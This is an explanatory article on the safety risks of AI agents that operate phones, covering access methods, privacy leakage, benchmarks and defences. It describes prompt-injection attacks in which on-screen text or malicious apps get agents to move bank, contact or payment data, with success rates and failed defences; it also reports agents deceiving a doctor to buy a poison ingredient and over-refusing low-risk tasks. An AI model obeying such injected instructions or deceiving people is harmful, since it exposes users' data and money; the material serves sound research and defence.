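# Safety risks of AI agents that operate phones and personal devices

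## How an AI agent reads and operates a phone

A phone agent is an AI system that carries out a user's request by operating the apps on a phone. If the user types or says "book me a ride to the airport", the agent opens the ride app, enters the destination, compares prices and prepares a booking that the user can complete with one tap. Older voice assistants could set a timer or start a song because a programmer had written that command in advance. A phone agent uses a large language model, usually one that can also interpret images, to work out the steps from what the screen shows. It can therefore use apps whose developers never added support for it.

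AI agents that operate phones reached ordinary buyers in 2026, on Google's Android phones and on a Chinese phone built around the assistant Doubao. Their safety problems come from the same access that makes them useful. For example, an agent might order the wrong dinner or obey instructions in a message from a stranger.

### One request, from first screen to checkout

The agent works in a loop. It reads the current screen, the model chooses an action (such as tapping, swiping, typing or going back), software carries out the action, and the agent reads the screen again to see the result. The loop runs until the model judges the task finished or needs the user's help, or until the agent reaches a step limit.

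When a user asks an agent to "order my usual dinner", no button in the food app is labeled "usual dinner", so the agent has to open the order history and infer which dish the user means, or ask. It can read the history because the user has already signed in to the app. According to Google's *Android Computer Control*, the developer guide to the system that Gemini uses, the agent works with each app's "existing local data and context", which in a food app can include saved addresses, past orders and a stored card.

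Siddiqui (2026), in *Google’s hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, asked Gemini, Google's assistant, to order from a nearby restaurant through the Indian delivery app Zomato. Gemini first got past a screen about dark mode that was blocking it. It then searched for the restaurant, found the dish, picked the right portion size and put the meal in the cart along with a free dessert. At payment it stopped and left the last step to the user. A fixed script of taps would probably have failed at the dark mode screen. Agents look at the screen again after every action so that they can cope with such surprises. Singh (2026), in *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, also got Gemini to repeat a coffee order from a few weeks earlier, after some back and forth.

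The stop at checkout is a takeover, a pause in which the user performs a step and then hands control back. A confirmation requires less of the user, who only approves the step before the agent performs it. According to Google's help page *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, the user handles passwords, payment details and final purchases, and Gemini aims to ask for approval before it messages a driver or changes a delivery address. If the user never completes the order, the food may stay in the cart.

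The loop can fail at any stage. In *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*, Favreau, Lo and colleagues (2026) examined 105 failed runs of a simple agent in which one model did all the planning, looking and acting. In 31 of them the agent misread the screen or picked the wrong element. In 20 it repeated the same failing action, and in nine it wrongly treated text as correctly entered. Their own system, built at the company Minitap, divides the work among five model-driven components and reads typed text back from the phone after entering it. The text on the device did not match the intended text in 14 of 387 such checks. This extra care takes time, and an early version of the system needed 281 seconds for a typical task, compared with 137 for the simple agent.

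### The ways in

A phone offers an agent several ways to see the screen and act on it. These methods differ in how much they expose and who must agree to their use.

| Way in | What the agent sees | What it can do | Who enables it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | Everything drawn on the current screen, pictures and advertisements included | Nothing alone; the taps need another channel | Depends on that channel |
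| Accessibility service | The accessibility tree of the open app | Tap, swipe and type in other apps | The user, in Android's settings |
| System-level rights | Screenshots of the apps the user has approved | Launch those apps, tap, swipe and type | The phone maker, then the user |
| Debugging connection | Screenshots and the list of screen elements | Tap and type, and run system commands | The user, in the developer settings |
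| Functions offered by an app | What the function returns | Only what the app's developer has declared | The app's developer and the platform |

A screenshot is the most general form of input because every app draws a screen for its human users. However, the model must work out from the image where to tap, and a slightly misplaced tap may press the neighbouring button. The model can avoid this work by using the accessibility tree, a structured list of the screen's buttons, fields and text that gives each element's label and position. Android provides the tree to accessibility services, which were made for people with disabilities and let one app read and operate the screens of others. The tree lacks information when an app leaves an icon unlabelled or shows a menu only as a photograph.

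Many agents use both a screenshot and a list of the elements on the screen. Favreau and colleagues gave both to the model that chose their agent's actions. Without the combination, the success rate was 3.3 percentage points lower on 90 tasks, each run twice, a difference small enough to be chance.

Gemini uses system-level rights to operate apps. Android's Computer Control framework lets an assistant preinstalled by the phone maker operate other apps, without changes to those apps, on a virtual display that runs in the background and leaves the visible screen free. The assistant must hold a privileged permission. It requests a session for up to six apps, which it uses one after another, and the system allows only one active session at a time. Android shows the user a permission dialog the first time the assistant tries to operate a given app. After that, the assistant can launch the app,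 capture its screen and simulate taps, swipes and typing, and either the user or the assistant can start a takeover.

A debugging connection goes through the Android Debug Bridge (ADB), a tool that lets a computer control a phone for software development. Researchers rely on it heavily, and Favreau and colleagues used it to run their tests. Midscene's *API reference (Android)*, the manual for a programming toolkit, describes an agent that controls any phone connected through ADB, including one attached to a different computer. ADB also accepts written commands, which can replace a long series of taps. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) compares agents that use such commands with agents that read the screen, and examines whether an agent needs the screen at all. A debugging connection is awkward for an ordinary owner to set up, and it gives an agent access to more of the phone than any other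 method in the table.

With functions, the agent never has to look at the app. Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* describes how this works on Android. A developer declares a function, for example one that creates a task from a title, a time and a location. Android adds the function to an index, and the agent looks it up, fills in the values from the user's request and calls it. The agent doesn't have to find or tap any buttons, and it receives only what the function returns. Coverage is limited because Android lets only authorized system assistants call other apps' functions, and developers who want Gemini to use theirs still have to go through a preview programme. Apple's counterpart is App Intents. Cassinelli's *App Intents Is The Engine Behind Some of the Most Delightful Experiences* quotes the Apple engineer Moe Mehrabi, who calls it a framework for expressing "your app’s actions and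 content to other parts of the system".

Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* tells developers that they are "fully in control" with AppFunctions, whereas the preinstalled assistant is in control with Computer Control. A developer can choose not to write functions for an app, but the app will still have a screen that the assistant can use. Google prefers direct connections where they exist, so if Gemini can finish a task through a connected app, it does so rather than operating the screen. Singh, however, found third-party apps less frustrating to use through the screen than through their direct connections.

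### The app sandbox, prompt injection and the confused deputy

Phones protect personal data mainly by keeping apps apart. Each app runs in an app sandbox, which stops it from reading another app's data, so a food app cannot open the chat app's messages. An app that needs something shared, such as the contacts, camera or location, has to request permission, which the user grants or refuses for that app. People can therefore judge each app separately. Someone who distrusts a game can still install it, reasonably sure that it can read little beyond its own data.

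An agent that works across apps can move data between them without breaching the sandbox that separates them. In one of Google's examples for AppFunctions, the user wants the ingredients of a noodle recipe, which someone has emailed, added to a shopping list. The agent searches the email app, extracts the ingredients and writes them into the shopping app. Neither app gains permission to read the other, but text from a private mailbox ends up in another company's app because the agent has access to both. The user wanted this transfer, but the agent could move a bank balance or a line from a private chat in the same way. The operating system used to determine whether such data could move between apps, but now that depends on the model's judgement.

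A stranger's text can also affect what an agent does in the user's apps, through prompt injection. This is text or an image that an AI system receives as data but follows as instructions. It is possible because a language model receives the user's request and the contents of the screen as parts of one input, with no firm boundary between what it should follow and what it should only read. For example, a restaurant's description could tell AI assistants to send the order to a different address, which a human customer would ignore but a model may do. Google's help page for Gemini gives similar cases, including an order placed without confirmation and messages sent through an app's chat, and warns that the instructions may be hidden from the user but visible to the agent.

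An agent manipulated this way is what security engineers have long called a confused deputy, a program with broad rights that someone without those rights tricks into using them. Whoever wrote the restaurant's description cannot access the user's phone or change an address there, but the agent can. The attacker therefore does not need to defeat the sandbox or obtain a permission, only to trick the agent into making the change. The potential damage depends on what the agent has the right to do, which is one reason Google confines Gemini to a virtual window and a list of approved apps.

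### Products at the end of 2026

Gemini's screen automation is the most widely documented of the products on sale. Google announced it in February as an early preview for food, grocery and ride apps (*Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android*, 2026). According to Siddiqui, it started in March with six apps, first on Samsung's Galaxy S26 series and later on Google's Pixel 10. By 12 November, the list of permitted apps on the stable version of Android 17 had grown to 114, with 20 more in a test version. The list includes Microsoft Word and Outlook, although Gemini cannot yet operate them. The feature reached the United Kingdom, India and Japan in November. That month, Google also brought Gemini Intelligence, the wider package that includes screen automation, to more phones, including the Motorola Signature 27 (Thirumalai, *Gemini Intelligence*, 2026).

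In China, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has put its assistant Doubao into phones made with the manufacturer ZTE. The first model, a technology preview, came out in December 2025. DoNews' *第二代豆包手机开售，智能体手机到了交卷时间* (2026) reports a production run of 30,000 units and says the assistant read the screen and simulated taps in other companies' apps, which led to a dispute with those companies within a day. The second model, the Nubia NaviX Ultra, went on sale in September 2026, and TechNode's *Nubia NaviX Ultra, the second-generation Doubao Phone, launches from RMB 5,999* (2026) gives its starting price as 5,999 yuan. The assistant answers questions about the screen and searches the photos, messages and notes stored on the phone, according to TechNode's *Doubao Phone Assistant launches consumer version with beta phone controls* (2026). Operating apps is still a beta feature. Ma (2026), in *Doubao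 consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus*, describes it as a mixture of simulated taps and supported tools, so Doubao combines two of the routes in the table. Popa (2026), in *China is rebuilding the smartphone around AI agents*, reported similar devices from two other Chinese firms, Honor and StepFun, in July.

Apple launched its rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, in beta on 14 September 2026. iClarified's *Apple Launches Siri AI Beta With Personal Context* (2026) lists its main abilities as using personal context, recognising what is on the screen, and taking actions in apps. Those actions run on App Intents, so their range depends on what developers declare, though it was already fairly wide at launch. Christoffel's *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone* (2026) draws on a trial in which the technology writer David Pogue gave the assistant 125 requests. Levytam's *Apple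 Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers* (2026) reported on 3 November that developers could test their apps' own custom actions and multi-step skills internally, but that App Store submissions would not open until spring.

ChatGPT on Android is not yet a phone agent in the sense used here. A user can make it the default assistant, but it only talks and answers in text. Mehta and AssembleDebug (2026), in *ChatGPT is eyeing Gemini’s job on Android*, found wording in the app's code on 27 November for placing calls, sending texts and reading the screen. OpenAI had not released any of these features and may never do so. Grush (2026), in *5 AI agents you can actually use on Android in 2026*, explains that two other well-known assistants, Anthropic's Claude Duet and Meta Muse, run on their own virtual machines. Duet keeps working when the phone is off and can reach connected services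 such as Gmail and Slack, but it cannot control the phone's system settings.

### AndroidWorld and current ability

The usual test of how well an agent can operate a phone is AndroidWorld, which Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues built at Google. It has 116 tasks in 20 real Android apps, for things such as calendars, contacts, maps and expenses. A program fills each task's template with fresh names and dates so that an agent cannot memorise the answers. Another program then decides whether the agent succeeded by checking the state of the device, such as whether the calendar now holds the right appointment. The best agent tested in the paper, *AndroidWorld* (May 2024), completed 30.6% of the tasks.

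That figure is now out of date. The human baseline is 80%, and by 9 November 2026 the public leaderboard listed five systems at 100%, each from a single trial. Favreau and colleagues tested their final system more thoroughly, running every task three times on versions of the tasks not used during development. It succeeded in 98.0% of runs on average, solving every task at least once and 94.0% of them all three times. The last number matters most to someone who repeats a task every day, because they would still have to watch an agent that fails one time in three.

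Much of the gain comes from the software around the model. In a test of an earlier version of the Minitap system on a subset of 90 tasks, a single model without this software succeeded 41.7% of the time, while the full system succeeded 79.4% of the time. However, the software could not make up for a weak model, and success fell to 10.0% when the researchers put a small, cheap one in the deciding role.

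The best agents score so high on AndroidWorld that it barely separates them, and harder tests are replacing it for that purpose. One is MobileWorld, which uses longer tasks that run across several apps. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* reports that GUI-Owl-1.5-32B scored 69.3% on AndroidWorld but 43.2% on MobileWorld. Newer models do much better on MobileWorld. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) gives 82.1% for Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter model within a limit of 50 steps, and 85.5% within 100. Even at AndroidWorld's 98%, an agent ordering dinner every night would get the order wrong about once in fifty evenings, and a live delivery app, with its pop-ups and sold-out dishes, is probably harder than AndroidWorld.

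## The messages, contacts and payment data an agent can reach

Even when an agent orders the right dinner, it has read the user's home address, order history and anything else the food app showed along the way. The possible harm depends on which data the agent reaches and where the screenshots go afterwards.

### What each kind of access makes possible

An agent that opens a chat to find the name of a restaurant also reads the rest of the visible conversation, including what the other person wrote. End-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender's and recipient's devices read a message, doesn't prevent this, because the phone has already decrypted the text on its screen. Google does not end-to-end encrypt the messages a user writes and sends through Gemini, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

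Text messages also carry one-time login codes, which banks and email providers send to check that the person logging in has the phone. An attacker who knows the password and can get the agent to pass on the code can log in to the account. Access to one inbox can therefore expose accounts in apps that the agent never used. Permission to send messages adds the risk of impersonation, because whatever the agent sends arrives under the user's name. A friend who receives a request for money can't tell that the user didn't write it.

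An address book mostly contains information about other people, who never saw the permission dialog and may not know that their friend uses an agent. Google acknowledges that Gemini processes personal data about others, for example when a user asks it to summarize an email from a named contact. A fraudster can use a leaked contact list to see who knows whom, which makes it easier to pose as a relative or colleague.

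An agent can spend money without seeing a card number, because shopping and delivery apps store the card and one tap on the order button can charge it. A customer can often cancel a meal order or dispute a card payment, but a transfer to another person's account may be impossible to reverse. Gemini is supposed to leave the final tap to the user, but Google lists placing an order without permission among its possible mistakes and holds the user responsible for unexpected purchases.

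Changes to settings can do damage long after the task ends. If the agent taps "Allow" when an app requests access to contacts, the app can keep reading them until someone withdraws the permission. Switching on an accessibility service for a malicious app would expose even more. A changed delivery address in a shopping app might go unnoticed until the next order.

Some agents can reach only part of this data. Gemini's screen automation works only in apps on Google's list. Siddiqui found that the app's signing certificate must also match, which should stop an impostor from using an approved app's name. Gemini makes calls and sends messages through a separate feature, Connected Apps, for which it collects call and message logs and contact details. An agent that works through an accessibility service or a debugging connection isn't restricted by Google's list.

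### From the screen to Google's reviewers

When Gemini orders dinner, it takes screenshots of the food app in its virtual window, and Google processes what happens there in the cloud, according to Li's *Gemini automation on Pixel 10, S26 can book rides and place orders*. Many other agents send screenshots to a cloud model because phones lack the computing power to run the most capable models.

In the 26 October 2026 version of its notice, Google warns that the screenshots "can include any info visible in the app". If a setting called Keep activity is on, trained reviewers look at screenshots and Google uses them to improve its services, which elsewhere in the notice includes training AI models. The notice describes human review of a subset of chats, so reviewers probably do not see every screenshot. They judge whether Gemini's responses were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better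 ones.

With the setting on, Google deletes saved activity after 18 months, unless the user chooses three months, 36 months or no automatic deletion. It keeps chats that reviewers have seen for up to three years, even if the user deletes the activity. With the setting off, Google keeps new chats for 72 hours and does not train its models on them unless the user sends feedback. Human reviewers may still look at these chats to protect Google, its users and the public. Turning the setting off also removes Gemini's access to some connected apps, including Google Workspace.

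Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, but a name in a screenshot can still identify the person. It also blurs the location it stores with a chat to an area of more than three square kilometres with at least 1,000 users, though a screenshot of a checkout page can show the street and house number. Google advises people not to use screen automation for tasks involving sensitive information. This advice is hard to follow even when ordering a food delivery, because the order needs a home address.

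### Why a capture holds more than the task needs

To open one conversation, an agent may take a screenshot of a list that previews a dozen others. If a notification with a bank alert or login code appears while a menu is loading, the next screenshot includes it. A hostile sender can also use a notification to give the agent instructions. Gemini's virtual window should keep most notifications out of its screenshots, but an agent working on the phone's visible screen lacks this separation.

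In *PriMobiBench*, Cen, Cong and colleagues (2026) measured how much private information a model could extract from an agent's screenshots. They recorded an agent doing ordinary tasks in 16 Android apps and planted details of 50 invented people in notifications, chats, order records and similar places on screen. Each run had about 11 screenshots and seven to ten private details. The study assumed that the model's provider, or someone else with access to the screenshots, only viewed them.

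In the paper's main result, GPT-5-mini, the best of the five models tested, found 82.5% of the planted details, although a separate breakdown gives 74.7%. When asked to build a profile of the user from a whole run, it got about 70% of the attributes right. Names, phone numbers and email addresses were easy, while habits and preferences, which a model has to infer from scattered clues, were much harder. People may miss those clues too. In a small study, 16 participants rated the risk to different kinds of information in screenshots. The models had correctly inferred 32% of the details that participants rated as low-risk or uncertain.

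The obvious remedy is to hide private details before the screenshot leaves the phone. Cen and colleagues used a second model to find the parts of each screen that were both private and irrelevant to the task, and pixelated them. GPT-5-mini's success at profiling fell from 69.5% to 47.2%, and the agents' rate of correct actions fell by 6% to 10%. Hiding private elements whether or not the task needed them protected slightly more but lowered the rate of correct actions by 15% to 20%. The paper's summary reports up to 58% less profiling with about 8% less performance, but those figures come from different versions of the method. Choosing what to hide also requires a model with eight billion parameters, which is a lot to run on a phone before every upload.

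*CAPED* (2026) masks unrelated content on the phone before upload, but masking can't protect a detail that the task requires, such as a delivery address. *PrivacyGuard* (2026) gives the cloud model placeholders instead of the real values. When the model issues a command to type a placeholder into the address field, a program on the user's side substitutes the real address before the command runs. The agent completed the task in 14 of 16 test runs on a Xiaomi 12S phone.

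### Agents that give away data unasked

Besides leaking data they see on screen, agents type personal details into forms that don't require them. *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 300 ordinary tasks in ten mock apps that imitated services such as DoorDash and Booking.com. The apps recorded everything the agent typed, including entries it never submitted. The agent could use some details freely, such as a name, but had to request permission for others, such as a phone number. A simulated user granted every request, so only the agent's own choices limited what it disclosed.

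The researchers looked for three faults: requesting data the task didn't need, re-entering a phone number or email address somewhere like a marketing box, and filling in optional personal fields. They combined these into a privacy score and counted how often an agent both finished the task and scored at least 0.7 out of 1. Claude Opus 4.6 finished the most tasks, 82.8%, but met both conditions on only 47.2%. Qwen 3.5 Plus did best on the combined measure, at 47.6%. Kimi K2.5 was the most careful on average but finished fewer tasks than either.

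All five models did worst on optional fields. For example, if an optional date of birth came between two required entries, an agent would tend to fill in all three. The agent already had the date and was allowed to use it, so the mistake had little to do with permissions. Tang and colleagues attribute it to a bias towards completion. Few people would expect a booking assistant to volunteer their date of birth, though some users might want every field filled in, and the 0.7 threshold is a judgement call.

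An earlier test measured whether agents notice private information at all. In *Mind the Third Eye! Benchmarking Privacy Awareness in MLLM-powered Smartphone Agents*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) showed seven models 7,138 scenes from phone apps, each with a request that involved something private, such as entering a password. A good response warned the user before going ahead. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a suitable warning about 19% of the time without a hint and about 67% with an explicit hint, the best result of any model. These models are now old, so the individual figures matter less than the gap between them, which suggests that the models could often recognise a risk when prompted but rarely raised it themselves. Every scene was privacy-sensitive, so an agent that interrupted its user with a warning at every step would have scored very well.

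### Data carried from one app to another

An app's developer can exploit this strong tendency to complete tasks. Suppose a user asks an agent to check a refund in a shopping app. The app displays a notice that it must first verify the refund account, with instructions to open the banking app, read the card number and balance, and type them into a form. An agent that complies gives the shopping app bank data that the phone's app sandbox would normally keep from it.

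Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Asked for My Data?*, built apps that make such demands and measured how often agents comply. Their apps obtained data in three ways, and the researchers demonstrated each with a well-known app as the source:

- **Retyping.** The agent reads data in one app and types it into another. It copied the merchant, amount, time and transaction number of a payment from the Chinese payment app Alipay.
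- **Sharing.** The agent uses the phone's own share menu. It sent a travel note from Google Keep that contained a home address and the dates of a trip, together with a contact's name and phone number.
- **Granting permission.** The agent taps "Allow", and the malicious app then reads the data itself. In this way the app obtained names and numbers from Google Contacts.

The main experiment covered 83 scenarios and 11 kinds of data, including photos, location, health records and text messages. It ran on Android, iOS and HarmonyOS, Huawei's operating system. The nine agents were Open-AutoGLM, ClawGUI-Agent, KnowAct-GUIClaw, Mobile-Agent-v3, Mobilerun, Minitap's mobile-use, AppClaw, Arbigent and PhoneAgent. The researchers paired them with five language models and ran every applicable combination five times, for a total of 14,650 runs. In each run the user asked for something harmless, such as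 the status of a request, and the attack counted as successful only if the target data reached the malicious app.

The attacks succeeded in 94.4% of runs. The success rate hardly varied between the three methods or between operating systems, and it was above 92% for every agent on every system the agent supported. It varied more between models. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the data away in 81.8% of runs, and the other four models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-VL and DeepSeek V4) did so in 96.5% to 98.9%. Of the 815 failed attacks, 458 failed only because the agent got stuck or ran out of steps. In the other 357, about 2.4% of all runs, the agent refused, cancelled or denied the request.

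Wu and colleagues then tested which parts of the attack mattered, using 391 cases in which it had worked. When they removed the on-screen instructions, the success rate dropped to 1.8%, because the agent no longer knew what the app required. When they kept the instructions but removed the block on the user's task, so that the agent could ignore the demand and still finish, the rate was 51.9%. Putting the instructions in an image instead of text made little difference.

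Malware scanners didn't help either. The researchers submitted all 83 malicious apps to VirusTotal, VirSCAN and Hybrid Analysis, and the Android and iOS apps to MobSF as well. None of the scanners flagged any of them. The apps contain only ordinary forms, permission requests and sharing functions, and the harm comes from how the agent uses them.

These figures measure how agents respond to a well-built trap, not how often a user would meet one. The nine agents do not include Gemini's screen automation, Siri AI or Doubao. For this attack to work on Gemini's screen automation, a malicious app would first have to get onto Google's list. That is an obstacle, though an approved app could still ask for more than it needs. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash are also among their makers' lighter models, and a stronger model might refuse more often. Still, success rates this high across nine different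 agents suggest that the weakness is general.

### What the defences achieved

Wu and colleagues tried eight defences. Five targeted the agent's decisions, and the researchers tested these on Open-AutoGLM with all five models. The simplest added a sentence to the user's request, telling the agent to use only the current app's data and permissions and to take no personal data from other apps. Another put general principles, such as sharing only necessary data, into the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. A third combined these two. The last two, adapted from existing research, checked the agent's actions. Task Alignment checked that they were consistent with the user's task, and Task Scope checked them against a set of permitted data flows.

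| Defence | Retyping | Sharing | Granting permission | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 93.3% | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| Rule in the user's request | 76.4% | 73.3% | 14.7% | 50.1% |
| Principles in the system prompt | 91.8% | 94.1% | 94.1% | 93.5% |
| Both | 67.3% | 71.9% | 20.0% | 49.4% |
| Task Alignment | 94.5% | 93.3% | 44.1% | 73.5% |
| Task Scope | 80.0% | 81.5% | 44.1% | 65.8% |

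The figures are attack success rates, so lower is better. General principles barely changed the rate, while a specific ban nearly halved it. Most of that reduction came from permissions, because tapping "Allow" is a distinct act that is easy to specify in a rule, whereas typing a phone number into a verification form looks like any other form-filling. Adding the principles to the ban lowered the rate for some models and raised it for others. It fell from 67.5% to 43.4% with GPT-5.6 Luna but rose from 60.2% to 72.3% with Claude Haiku 4.5. The ban would also interfere with legitimate tasks, such as adding the ingredients from an emailed recipe to a shopping list, because they require the agent to take data from another app.

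The other three defences hid the source app's content from the agent, and the researchers tested them with GPT-5.6 Luna on all nine agents. Blocking screen capture cut the average success rate from 98.5% to 54.0%. The rate fell to zero on HarmonyOS and to 44.4% on Android but did not change on the iPhone, where the protection reacts to recording and mirroring but generally allows single screenshots. Restricting the accessibility tree had no effect, either alone or combined with the screen block. An agent that loses one view of the screen can often use another. An app that blocked every view would stop the theft, but the user could no longer ask the agent to check a bank balance.

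## Mistakes and harmful requests, and how benchmarks measure them

An agent can do harm on a phone even when no app is malicious and nobody is trying to trick it. It might misread the screen and message the wrong person, or finish the task but delete something by mistake along the way. The user might also ask for something harmful, and the agent might comply.

### Wrong taps and side effects

An agent can write exactly the message a user wanted and still cause trouble by sending it to the wrong person, such as a manager named Anna instead of a sister with the same name. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 benchmarks for agents of all kinds. It describes wrong details, such as the wrong email recipient or bank account, as the most common fault when an agent carries out an otherwise sensible plan.

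Side effects are harder to notice because the task succeeds. A user who asks an agent to free up storage may find out weeks later that it deleted the only copies of some photos. *OSGuard* (2026) tests for this problem on desktop computers. It takes tasks that an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 could already complete and adds a hazard that a careless agent could run into. The agent finished 62.2% of the altered tasks safely and 37.8% unsafely, and did worst where the hazard was overwriting or deleting data. A lack of skill at the original tasks doesn't explain the unsafe results.

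### How errors add up

A phone task takes many steps, and the agent can go wrong at each one. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, and errors at different steps are independent, the chance of at least one error in *n* steps is 1 − *p*ⁿ. An agent that is 99% reliable per step has about an 18% chance of making at least one error in a 20-step task (1 − 0.99²⁰).

| Reliability per step | 14 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
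|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 51% | 64% | 92% |
| 99% | 13% | 18% | 39% |
| 99.9% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 4.9% |

In the phone simulator *MobileGym* (2026), successful runs took about 8 to 14 steps on average, depending on the model. Tasks that cross several apps can take far more steps. To finish a 20-step task without error 99% of the time, an agent would need to get 99.95% of steps right.

One simplification in the formula is that it treats errors as independent. Real errors tend to cluster, because an agent that has misunderstood an app will probably misunderstand it again. Favreau and colleagues saw this in failed runs where an agent repeated the same failing action. When errors cluster, fewer runs contain an error than the formula predicts, but the runs that do contain several.

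Agents can also correct their own errors, since they look at the screen again after every action. An agent that corrects nine out of ten of its errors would leave an uncorrected error in about 2% of 20-step tasks instead of 18%. Such corrections probably help explain the best agents' high scores on AndroidWorld. Researchers have rarely measured self-correction in safety tests, and Li and colleagues found no benchmark among the 40 whose main purpose was to test how one error leads to others.

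### Errors that can and cannot be undone

An agent can fix a mistake only until it does something irreversible. It can remove the wrong dish from a cart, but once someone has read a message, the agent can't take it back. Many errors stay harmless for a while. If the agent opens the chat with the wrong Anna at step 3, it does no harm until it taps "Send" at step 12.

*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 700 risky moments in phone use by how an unsafe action would harm the user. In 340 of them, the user could reverse the result at some cost. Another 173 involved irreversible financial loss, 117 involved destruction, such as deleting data, and 70 involved irreversible social harm. The user therefore could not easily undo the result in just over half of the moments.

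*MobileGym* includes 14 high-stakes tasks, such as transferring money, linking a bank card and closing an account. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 67.9% of them. That figure measures only skill, so it counts a transfer that never went through the same as one that went to a stranger. Only two of the 40 safety benchmarks that Li and colleagues reviewed weight failures by severity. In most of the others, an unnecessary notification can count as much as $10,000 sent to the wrong account.

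### Requests that an agent should refuse

A user can direct an agent to commit fraud or harass people. Phones suit this misuse because some apps offer private messages or livestream comments only on the phone, and many apps lack the tools that websites use to detect automation.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, tested such requests on real phones with 27 commercial apps. The Fudan University team counted a request as misuse if carrying it out would break one of six laws and regulations. They expanded 144 cases based on official reports of violations into 1,381 test requests, all in plain language and without the usual tricks for getting around a model's safety training.

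Five models attempted 50 of the tasks on a physical phone and completed 68.8% of them on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 43 of the 50. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, a small model that anyone can download, completed 39 and took 58 seconds per task, compared with 78 seconds for a person. In one run not included in these results, Claude Opus 4.8 invented a medical history and persuaded an online doctor to write a prescription. It then ordered and paid for a drug that can be used as an ingredient in a highly toxic substance. One run is not enough to estimate how often this would happen.

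The legal definition of misuse makes the averages harder to interpret. Harassment and abuse are the largest category, at 38.1% of the original cases, and few people would defend them. But the benchmark also counts advocating against marriage and showing off wealth as misuse, and both are lawful speech in many countries. An agent that helps with such a post breaks the benchmark's rules but isn't necessarily doing anything dangerous.

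The models often carried out instructions that they could recognise as harmful. When the researchers asked GUI-Owl-1.5-8B whether the instructions were harmful, it identified 68.8% of them, yet it carried out almost all of the same instructions when given them as tasks. Sun and colleagues looked for a cause inside the model and found that the neurons they associate with safety were much less active when a harmful instruction came as a task than when it came as a question. Stimulating those neurons restored some refusals.

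Some misuse involves actions that are harmless one at a time. Anyone may report an offensive post or leave a bad review, but an agent that does it hundreds of times can silence a person or ruin a competitor. Checking each action separately would miss this. Sun and colleagues report that simple defences stopped many of the obvious violations but did little against coordinated reviews and fake traffic.

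### MobileSafetyBench

MobileSafetyBench tests harmful requests, careless mistakes and prompt injection together. Researchers at KAIST in South Korea and the University of Texas at Austin first presented it in 2024, and the AI conference AAAI published the paper in March 2026.

*MobileSafetyBench* (Lee, Hahm and colleagues, 2026) has 250 tasks: 100 low-risk, 100 high-risk and 50 with prompt injection. Smaller numbers in other accounts come from earlier versions. For example, Lee (2024), in a talk of the same title, described 100 tasks, half for helpfulness and half for safety. The 250 tasks come from only 110 distinct scenarios. The researchers doubled the 100 everyday scenarios by adding a version of each with a hint about the steps, and they turned ten injection scenarios into 50 by translating or rewording the attack.

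The tasks run on an Android emulator, a program that imitates a phone on a computer. The emulator has 13 apps, including ones for messaging, notes, calendars and stock trading, as well as mock banking and social media apps. The agent receives a screenshot and a list of the screen's elements. It gets at most 15 steps, or 20 if it has to message several people.

Some tasks share an instruction and differ only in what is on the phone. In one pair, the user asks the agent to share a picture over Bluetooth. The picture is harmless in the low-risk version and shows a credit card in the high-risk version. An agent that shares both pictures has ignored the danger, but one that shares neither may not know how to use Bluetooth. To check that the two groups differ, ten people rated the possible harm of each scenario from 1 (negligible) to 4 (severe). Low-risk scenarios averaged 1.18 and high-risk scenarios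 averaged 2.90, with no overlap between the groups.

A program scores each run by inspecting the phone's files, the apps' databases and the agent's actions. It calculates how often the agent completed the task and how often it refused or asked for the user's consent. A good agent completes the low-risk tasks and refuses the high-risk ones or asks for consent. The run ends when the agent asks, so the scores don't measure whether it would have respected the user's answer.

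#### The first results

The 2024 models show why the benchmark needs both low-risk and high-risk tasks. GPT-4o completed 82% of the low-risk tasks but also 60% of the high-risk ones, and it refused or asked on only 31% of those. On the high-risk tasks alone, Microsoft's small model Phi-4 would look cautious because it refused 67% of them, but it also refused 73% of the low-risk tasks and completed only 3%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came closer to the ideal, completing 73% of the low-risk tasks and refusing 64% of the high-risk ones. GPT-5, which the researchers added later, had the best balance, but no model refused more than 70% of the high-risk tasks.

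Agents usually refused when the instruction itself contained an obvious warning sign, such as the address of an illegal website. They refused less often when the sign was in slang, earlier in a chat, or in a picture. Lee and colleagues describe an agent that looked up driving directions to a place mentioned in a text message without detecting that the conversation was about a drug deal.

As in the study by Sun and colleagues, some models recognised risks that they did not handle safely as agents. When the researchers showed GPT-4o the risky content and asked about it, it identified the risk in 92% of cases, but it handled only 36% safely as an agent. The figures were 92% and 66% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 80% and 82% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which showed no such gap.

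Making GPT-4o write down its safety concerns before choosing each action raised its refusal rate on high-risk tasks from 6% to 36% and lowered its completion rate on low-risk tasks only from 84% to 82%. Giving it a list of safety rules without having it write down its concerns raised refusals to only 10%. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, refused 61% of high-risk tasks without writing down its concerns and 86% when it did. But o1 took about 18 to 25 seconds per step, compared with less than five for GPT-4o.

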